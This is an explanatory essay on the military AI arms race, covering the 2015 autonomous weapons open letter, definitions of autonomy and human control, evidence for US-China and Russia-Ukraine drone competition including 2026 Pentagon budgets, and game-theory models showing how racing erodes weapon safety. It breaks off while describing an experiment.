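# The military AI arms race: its risks for weapon safety and for public trust in civilian AI

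## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that plans supply convoys to weapons that pick their own targets. Many AI researchers worry about the weapons. They expect states to compete to build them, and war to become more dangerous as a result. They also fear that the public may turn against all AI after watching it kill people, including systems that read X-rays or steer cars.

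The worries about weapon safety and public trust in civilian AI both appear in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), a four-paragraph statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, helped to organise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced the letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires.

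### The 2015 letter

The idea for the letter was Russell's, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022) traces the story back to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked for support in a new campaign against "killer robots". Governments took up the subject the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Russell addressed their 2015 meeting in Geneva as an AI expert. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela approved of what he said, but the Americans and the British did not. The letter followed that summer. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had made similar arguments since 2013, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*,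 but now researchers were making them.

In *Open letter on AI weapons*, Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories at launch. Russell later counted 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories, along with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The signatures show wide support for the view among prominent people in the field, but they don't establish the signatories' claim that "most AI researchers" shared it, because people who disagreed did not sign.

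The signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than a ban on military AI. They left out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose the targets of both. They also thought that AI could make battlefields safer in many other ways, and researchers gave Communications of the ACM (2015) the examples of robots that clear mines and software that translates between soldiers and civilians. Signing was not a pledge to avoid weapons work. Russell told the magazine that a person could consistently work on AI weapons, for instance to defend a country against an unprovoked attack, while arguing for a ban on them. No ban exists yet. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 governments gave themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, without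 committing to binding rules.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does not need to be conscious or malicious to do this. Russell explains the idea with a chess program. People write the program and start it, but it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and picks its own moves there. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up after launch, information that the person who launched it did not have.

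Where autonomy begins is harder to settle. Walsh said in 2015 that the letter's drafters had deliberately left the word undefined to give diplomats room to bargain, and that there were "many shades of grey". Diplomats have since produced a working definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of governmental experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems in Geneva. It covers any system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person has set the parameters of the target beforehand. Shortly before the group agreed on its final report in September 2026, its chair explained in a United Nations session that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended.

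A weapon can meet a definition this broad without using any AI. The science journalist Nic Fleming gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo from 1943 that used microphones to home in on German submarines. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore wanted a narrower definition that included the word "identify", because without it the talks might extend to ordinary guided missiles. The 2015 signatories had newer weapons in mind, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria and kill them.

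A decision-support system proposes targets or plans for a person to accept or reject, but does not carry out the attack itself. Walsh gave the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, by mistake in 1988. In Walsh's view, software that identified targets more accurately would help prevent such disasters, with people still deciding whether to fire. That benefit depends on people weighing the software's advice. The Geneva draft includes a request that states guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting such advice without scrutiny.

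Human control comes in degrees. A person may have to approve each attack, or the weapon may attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. Warship crews can operate Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at incoming missiles, in this second way. In other cases nobody can intervene, as with Fido once it was in the water. The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, may be a more recent example. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that such drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and takes the attacks to have been autonomous, though "remotely" could mean that a person was piloting the drones.

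One machine can fall at more than one point on this scale. In 2015, Russell told NPR about sentry robots in the Korean Demilitarized Zone that can track a person from two miles away and kill with a rifle. A switch determines whether they wait for a human's approval or fire on their own. Under the UN chair's test of capability, such a robot would seem to count as an autonomous weapon in either mode.

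The sentry robot is also an awkward case for the letter. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive weapons only, and most people would call a robot that guards a border defensive. Yet Russell brought it up when explaining why robots that hunt people are "repulsive". The International Committee of the Red Cross draws the line by target instead. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

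### The same software in cars and weapons

Civilian AI is AI for ordinary life, business, medicine and research, and much of it would work in a weapon with little change. Russell made this point in Geneva by listing what an autonomous weapon needs, which is a vehicle, a way to perceive its surroundings, a way to make tactical decisions and a lethal payload. By 2015, civilian engineers had built nearly everything except the lethal payload. Hobbyists flew quadcopters, and AI systems made tactical decisions in multiplayer video games. Self-driving cars ran software that tracked people and vehicles in video, and the same software can track targets for a weapon.

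Russell thought the weapon was in some ways easier to build than a self-driving car. A car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards, and a commander who wants better odds can send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. That hardly matters if going wrong means a harmless miss, but if it means hitting a bus, the commander has made success more likely by putting the passengers at greater risk. Harm that falls on people other than the force that fields the weapon is external harm, and an armed force has weaker reasons to prevent it than to prevent its own losses.

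Weapons and civilian products share software, which contributes to both of the researchers' worries. It makes the weapons hard to contain, because the parts are on sale everywhere. It also gives the public some reason to connect a weapon with a civilian product, since both use the same techniques and sometimes come from the same companies.

### The race and the safety claim

An arms race is a rapid build-up in which each rival arms because the other does. The signatories thought one "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, don't need costly materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant power could mass-produce them. In time the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories also mentioned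 the argument that a state may go to war more readily if it risks fewer of its own soldiers.

The weapons in this forecast would be dangerous even if they worked as intended, just as a Kalashnikov is. Russell has since come to think that the campaign made a strategic mistake by stressing accidental targeting early on, and that the larger danger is a cheap weapon that does exactly what its owner wants. One person might one day be able to release a million small armed drones at once from a single shipping container.

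The safety claim is separate. It holds that competition to field AI weapons makes them less safe. Weapon safety here means how reliably a weapon does what its users intend, without hitting the wrong targets, such as civilians or their own side, or starting an unwanted fight. The claim starts from the premise that there is a race, and adds that rivals in a hurry will accept weapons they would otherwise have tested for longer or controlled more closely. The letter does not include that second step. Russell came closer to it in 2022 when he listed the common practical objections to autonomous weapons, including that an enemy might hack them and turn them on their owners, or that a false alarm might trigger real, automated retaliation. In a 2024 paper, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues renewed the wider warning about risks to both international stability and AI research.

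The American and British delegations in Geneva have generally argued that automatic target identification improves speed, precision and accuracy and so reduces the risk to civilians. Russell replies that this holds only if armies use autonomous weapons much as they now use drones. Total harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the harm in each, so a weapon that halved the harm per attack but led to four times as many attacks would double the total. Evidence about accuracy alone therefore cannot settle whether autonomous weapons would reduce harm to civilians.

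### The backlash claim

The signatories stated the second worry in one sentence of the letter, writing that most AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons, "potentially creating a major public backlash against AI that curtails its future societal benefits". Russell said in the NPR interview that people find the idea of robots that track and kill humans repulsive, and that this revulsion could extend to AI research and robots generally.

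The argument about public trust is that when people notice military uses of AI and dislike them, they come to dislike civilian AI too, a transfer of attitude known as spillover. People then use AI less, funders withdraw money, or governments restrict research, so society loses benefits.

Any of these links can fail even if the others hold. Armed forces keep a good deal secret, and some people may welcome a weapon that spares their own soldiers. Russell cites a poll in which 61% of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. This is decent evidence that people dislike such weapons, but it doesn't show what they think of medical software. The signatories feared a loss of trust in the whole field, but people appalled by a weapon may blame the army or the company that supplied it and think no worse of AI in general. Even a general distrust of AI might change little, since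 people keep using plenty of things they distrust. A drop in use would harm society only if the lost use was worthwhile.

Long chains are more fragile than they may seem. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 24% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, and each link is a matter of degree, so a mild backlash that does mild harm is also possible. The signatories hedged their claim with the word "potentially".

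The signatories cited chemists and biologists, most of whom, they wrote, have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and have broadly supported the international agreements that prohibit them. The comparison shows that scientists can oppose a military use of their subject without giving the subject up. It is weaker as evidence for a backlash, because the signatories did not argue that poison gas had turned the public against chemistry, or that the treaties had rescued chemistry's reputation. In Russell's history of the precedent, a group of American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, renounced them in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security. This is a precedent for the letter's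 argument about cheap weapons that spread, but biology's reputation played no part in Russell's account.

### "Born tarnished"

Within a week, *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (Welsh, 2015) appeared in reply on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. It objected to the idea that weapons would tarnish a previously untainted science. If military applications tarnish a field, Sean Welsh argued, "then AI was born tarnished". Alan Turing, one of AI's founders, worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. TCP/IP, the set of rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, also had military beginnings; Welsh asserted that it was created to preserve command of nuclear missiles. The US Army funded Martin Seligman's work on positive psychology, and the Israeli military partly funded and inspired Daniel Kahneman's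 research on fast and slow thinking. Society has benefited from all of this work, and hardly anyone objects to it because of its military origins.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that military funding or origins are enough to discredit a field. The public's enthusiasm for the internet also shows that the later links in the chain can fail. But the signatories predicted how people would react to machines that choose whom to kill, and none of Welsh's examples is such a machine. Codebreaking at Bletchley Park is a particularly poor test, because the British government kept it secret until the 1970s and the public could not have reacted against it before then.

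Welsh also complained that the letter amounted to telling researchers to retreat from autonomous weapons altogether. Russell's remark that a signatory could consistently work on such weapons is evidence against this reading. However, Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describing the signatories as experts who "don't want anything to do with this". Welsh wanted researchers instead to study the laws of war, find out by experiment which of a soldier's duties a machine can perform, and leave policy until they had the results. If researchers could make weapons that killed fewer civilians, the safety claim would be weaker. Welsh did not address whether they could do so while rival states were hurrying to arm.

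He did deny that a race could still be prevented. The "global AI arms race", he said, "started in the 1940s and has never stopped". If so, the signatories posed a false choice when they asked whether to start one. But an arms race requires rivals who each build because the other is building, and his examples show only that armed forces have long funded and used computing.

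## Is there an arms race in military AI?

A state may buy drones because its rival has them, or because they are cheap and worked well in another country's war. Only purchases made for the first reason are part of an arms race. The two kinds of purchase look much alike from outside, which is one reason people who agree about the facts still disagree about whether a race is under way.

### Abnormal growth and the security dilemma

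International relations scholars usually call a military build-up an arms race only if it is unusually fast. In 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace strictly defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The rivalry must cause the growth, so a rise that a government orders to create jobs doesn't count. The rivals must also have comparable strength, and each must shape its foreign and defence policy largely around the other.

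*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) tests military AI against Wallace's figures for "abnormal" growth in defence spending. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes 20 or 25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5%, a little over seven at 10%, and about three at 25%. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for a rapid rise in spending or forces. Britain and Germany's battleship building before the First World War fits that description, as does the nuclear build-up by the United States and the Soviet Union.

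The security dilemma explains how states can end up in an arms race without wanting one. In this dilemma, as Robert Jervis described it in 1978, many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Suppose a state buys armed drones to guard its coast. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the drones will stay there, so it buys some too. The first state takes that purchase as proof that it was right to worry, and buys more.

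AI may make the dilemma worse because a rival's software is hard to inspect, which gives governments some reason to assume the worst about it. Governments can count a rival's ships and aircraft. But as Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, it is very hard to know whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting.

A state can be right to arm even if a rival responds. The scholar Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure can deter it from attacking. Arming does harm when the rival's response leaves both states poorer and no safer, or makes war worse. For example, Germany took an interest in chemical weapons during the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither side much of an advantage.

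### Scharre's case against the term

Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His 2021 article begins with the sentence "There is no AI arms race." He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon such as a missile or a tank, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. Countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, as they once competed to industrialise, and the economic gains could matter more to their long-run power than any weapon.

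Scharre also argues that the United States and China do not meet Wallace's condition on spending. Bloomberg analysts estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion. Scharre accepts that the two countries arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since they are rivals of roughly comparable strength who watch each other closely.

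Scharre still held this view in the 2025 interview, where he put AI at about 1% of the US defence budget. "That's not even a priority," he told Rodriguez, and said the Pentagon's spending showed that its real priority was the F-35 fighter. He described an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. He thought American AI companies might lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, but that the US military was at least five years behind the best civilian AI, and perhaps ten. A lead of a few months matters little to a military that takes years to adopt new technology, so the advantage goes to whichever military reorganises itself better. Two months later his own think tank, the Center for a New American Security, used the phrase he objects to when it posted another interview with him under the title "Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race".

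The 2015 letter was about AI weapons, not AI as a whole, which Scharre rightly says is not a weapon. A drone that selects its own targets is a weapon, and drones can be counted. Budget share is also a poor test of a race, because it measures the level of spending, while Wallace's definition concerns growth. A programme that rises from 0.1% of a budget to 1% in three years has grown roughly tenfold and would still look negligible. A race also doesn't have to dominate a country's spending. Germany spent more on its army than on its fleet throughout its naval race with Britain.

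### The American orders of 2026

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since adopted the language of racing. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. He called the change a "race" in which "speed wins", and told officials to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. The memo launched seven projects, including a contest to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, AI agents to help plan and run battles, and a service that gives three million staff access to leading models.

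Hegseth refers to "adversaries" but names no rival country, and writes that the pace of commercial innovation in America is fuelling the race. Under Wallace's definition that is a domestic cause, which counts against calling the programme part of an arms race. Open Arsenal, one of the seven projects, fits the definition better. It is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and a system for responding as fast as possible to what other countries build is close to what scholars mean by an arms race.

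On 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, partly because of what rivals were doing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he complained that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors went on deploying AI and "sophisticated autonomous technologies". He gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt new models quickly.

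On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots through all the services. The reason was again domestic. Hegseth said that the Pentagon's system for buying equipment could not keep up with changes on the battlefield (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander and requires the command to begin operating by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, though the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if it did not act.

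### Does the spending qualify?

The American budget request for 2027 would easily pass Wallace's test. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) totals $1.5 trillion, about 42% more than the year before. It includes $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, a total of $74.2 billion. For 2026, the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, a total of $16.5 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). If the categories match, the request rose 350% in a year.

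Most of the new money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Its budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The sum would exceed the defence budget of Ukraine, South Korea or Israel.

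However, Congress may not fund the full request. Puresource News, a minor outlet, reports that all but about $1 billion of the group's money depended on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, and that the group would have up to five years to commit it. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in November that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's draft, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group. These figures are far below the Pentagon's request, though some of the gap may be because the Senate's categories are narrower.

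The same goes for defence spending overall. If $1.5 trillion is a 42% rise, the current budget is about $1.06 trillion. The Senate committee proposes $1.07 trillion, which would be almost no increase, although the two figures cover slightly different accounts. Whether the United States crosses Wallace's threshold in 2027 therefore depends on a vote that Congress has not yet taken.

Even the full request would be weak evidence of an *AI* arms race, because it also covers drones that people fly by remote control, supply networks and defences against other countries' drones. Nobody has a reliable figure for the AI alone. Scharre said that when Bloomberg's analysts looked for one, the Pentagon had no good answer.

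The officials who presented the request also gave reasons other than a rival's build-up. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon wanted to take advantage of what it had seen in Ukraine, where drones fight other drones cheaply and in large numbers. The Associated Press article *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) links the request to the weapons that American forces used in the war with Iran. A state with no serious rival might draw the same lessons from combat.

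### Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

Russia and Ukraine come much closer to a race in which each side builds because the other does. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that Russian forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023, and that Russia planned to make nearly ten times as many in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025.

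Wallace's definition still fits Ukraine awkwardly, because countries at war spend more to replace what they lose, and Ukraine is arming against an invasion that has already happened. The looser idea of an arms race from biology, which appears in Scharre's article, fits better. A predator's claws and its prey's armour improve in response to each other, and neither animal ends up ahead. Whitney described drones and the defences against them as changing within weeks, whereas normal defence production takes years.

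Most of this is a race in drones rather than in autonomous weapons. Scharre told Rodriguez in 2025 that people flew most of the tens of thousands of drones at the front by remote control, and that the drones did not really cooperate with one another. But *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), by two American law professors, states that both countries also deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, visiting professor Peter Quaranto cites reports that both have used AI to guide swarms of drones past air defences. The drone race gives each side a reason to automate, because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

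Other countries are learning from the war without joining that race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a working "learning community" through which systems tested in battle are spreading. It distinguishes reciprocal racing from parallel modernisation, in which countries adopt the same technology at the same time for their own reasons. Copying a weapon that works is modernisation, even if several rivals do it at the same time. Quaranto also mentions Israel's use of AI to find targets for airstrikes in Gaza, which is hard to explain as a response to a rival's AI because Hamas had nothing comparable.

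### The United States and China

If great powers are in an arms race in military AI, it is most likely between the United States and China. The Pentagon started a programme called Replicator in 2023 to buy thousands of cheap, expendable drones, particularly for the Pacific, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The programme was clearly a response to China, and Puresource News describes it that way, but it had stalled by 2025, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China first among the four "increasingly aligned adversaries" it cites to justify higher spending. At an exercise in 2025, China's army showed off four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons.

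Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, and China's official figures don't show it. Beijing announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below the level he associated with arms races. Many foreign analysts believe that China spends considerably more than it admits, but that would not necessarily mean its spending is growing faster. China does not publish a budget for military AI, so spending in that area could be growing rapidly without standing out in the total.

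American politicians constantly talk about a race with China, but they often mean AI in general. Arbel and Tokson quote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and promises economic and military benefits to whichever country has the largest AI industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A race to build the best chatbots or the first superintelligence could have enormous military consequences, but it is different from a race to field weapons.

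Arbel and Tokson deny that even the wider AI race is real. They argue that a race has a finish line and competition in AI has none. They also argue that knowledge leaks, so the leader's progress helps its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. The finish-line argument is weaker than they suggest, because the battleship race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either. The point about leaks is more useful, because a military gains less by rushing for a lead in software if that lead lasts only months. But a weapon also depends on hardware and factories, and Arbel and Tokson concede that the United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades.

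On the public evidence, the United States and China face a security dilemma and run some programmes in response to each other, but their spending has not surged simultaneously, as an arms race in Wallace's sense would require. That judgement could change quickly, because Chinese secrecy limits the evidence and Congress could still pass an American spending plan in full, though that seems unlikely.

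### Acting as if there were a race

The risk to weapon safety depends less on whether the competition in military AI counts as an arms race than on what leaders believe about their rivals. An official deciding whether to test a weapon for another six months has to guess how far a rival has got. If the official wrongly believes that the rival is about to pull ahead and cancels the tests, the weapon enters service with the same undetected faults as it would in a real race. Scharre gave this warning in the same article in which he denied that there was a race. He advised governments to put more effort into testing and to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" that might tempt other states to take shortcuts.

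Hegseth used exactly that phrase in the Department of War strategy. The memo tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, the trials and reviews that a weapon goes through before and after it is fielded. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in law. Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", which means that an AI system's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. This is direct evidence that the head of a major military connects racing with accepting more risk, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon skipped a test. Trump's order in June is more cautious in places, since it requires agencies to test AI systems and make sure that they are reliable and controllable.

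Some of the talk of an arms race may be insincere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians and executives in the United States, and to some extent in China, use the story of an arms race to oppose regulation. Officials can also use it to win larger budgets. But sincerity makes little difference to the people who carry out the orders. Hegseth's strategy has the Pentagon's AI office rank projects by speed and impact every month, which gives managers of low-ranked projects a reason to hurry whether or not Hegseth believes in the race.

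Foreign governments can't tell whether such talk is sincere either. Arbel and Tokson suggest that talk of a race may create one, as each country takes the other's faster investment as a sign of aggressive intent and speeds up in turn. This is the security dilemma again, except that countries are reacting to speeches and budgets rather than weapons. The mechanism is plausible, though they don't give an example of a Chinese weapons programme that sped up because of American rhetoric.

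Whether the race is real matters more for choosing a remedy. If leaders wrongly believe their rivals are racing, better intelligence or more openness might persuade them to slow down. If a rival really is rushing weapons into service, a country that takes time to test its own may fall behind, so it will want assurance that the rival is slowing down too.

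## Why would competition lead armed forces to field less safe weapons?

Armies want weapons that work, because a drone that attacks the wrong truck wastes a warhead and may kill soldiers on its own side. An army with a dangerous rival might test its weapons more carefully than an army without one, because it is more likely to need them. The claim that competition makes weapons less safe therefore needs supporting reasons. The most precise ones come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide.

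### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (published in a journal in 2016), presents a simple model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They thought the model also suited other races with a large reward for finishing first, and later researchers have adapted it many times.

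In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team's capability is random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's technology works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the winner uses what it has built. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is the enmity between rivals. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 makes a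 rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

The maximum µ determines how much a team can gain by taking risks. When µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities and almost any of them can win by dropping its precautions, but when µ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway.

### How a narrow lead reduces safety

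Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Only the two most capable teams matter, and Δ is the gap between them. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race.

If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions. If it goes just below that level, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

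s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader's best choice is a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity. This is the highest level at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution, which is the maximum safety level of 1, and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader would prefer to be safer, but if it chose a level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.3. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it would rather have a 30% chance of success than none. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. The runner-up could still overtake by dropping to just under 0.3, but it would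 gain nothing by doing so, because a safe win by the leader is now worth 0.6 to it and has a 50% chance of happening, which also comes to 0.3. At that enmity, a leader who was 0.4 ahead could be completely safe without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

Adding rivals raises the chance of disaster, because extra teams tend to narrow the gap between the top two. With µ and enmity both at 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. With enmity at 0.4, the figures are 35% and 60%. Each team in the model knows the odds exactly and deliberately accepts a risk that it would never have taken alone.

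### Shortcuts that pay one developer and hurt them all

Taking a shortcut on safety sometimes makes sense. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy is most successful. Suppose that skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but brings a probability p of losing everything. If everyone skips them, each developer does, on average, 1.5 × (1 − p) times as well as if everyone had been careful. This is more than 1 when p is below a third, so they are all better off taking the risk.

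The calculation is different for an individual developer when the prize for finishing first is large. Two careful developers share the prize, as do two careless ones, but a careless developer takes all of it from a careful one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, a careless developer can expect three times as much of the prize as a careful one, before allowing for its extra speed and the risk. A developer therefore gains by being careless as long as 3 × 1.5 × (1 − p) is more than 1, or until p reaches about 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, all the developers would be better off if they were all careful, but competition makes them careless.

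### Rivals that are behind but not beaten

Armies can usually delay fielding a weapon until they have learned more about it. *Racing to the Precipice* does not give its teams this option, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that have it. In each period, both states may learn more about a risky technology. Each then decides whether to use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

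A state can trade safety for performance in how it uses a weapon, as well as in how long it tests the weapon. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more likely if communications failed, but Eisenhower knew that it also raised the risk that someone further down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake.

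The main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a lagging state may use its version of a technology before learning how to make it safe if the two states are very hostile and that version has a fair chance of success. If they are only moderately hostile, or its version would hardly work, the lagging state waits. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader can hope to win fairly, but a runner who is slightly too far behind may cut a corner. The leading state may then hurry too, to end the race before the lagging state causes a disaster.

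This result partly contradicts the earlier model, in which a tie is the most dangerous position. In this model, a state that catches up has also learned more, so it can get the same performance at less risk. Because the results differ, it would be rash to use either model to decide whether the world would be safer if China's military AI were closer to America's. In both models, though, hostility never makes the race safer.

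Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, both states always use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither uses it. Engineers who reduced the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then use the technology. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a related result for two AI companies that share the risk of disaster. The companies keep racing if the risk is low, but they cannot race permanently if it is high.

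Autonomous weapons could follow the same pattern. Stafford and colleagues suggest that partial improvements might convince governments that such weapons are safe enough to field even though serious risks remain. In their model, safety improvements still reduce the total risk if they are large enough or if states would have fielded the weapon anyway.

### An experiment with a race

These models describe what perfectly rational players would do, or what would spread if people copied successful strategies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 choices after the first round.

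Each player ran a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, a safe move took the company forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

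The winner, or both players after a tie, might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had made unsafe moves a third of the time would have a 20% chance of a setback.

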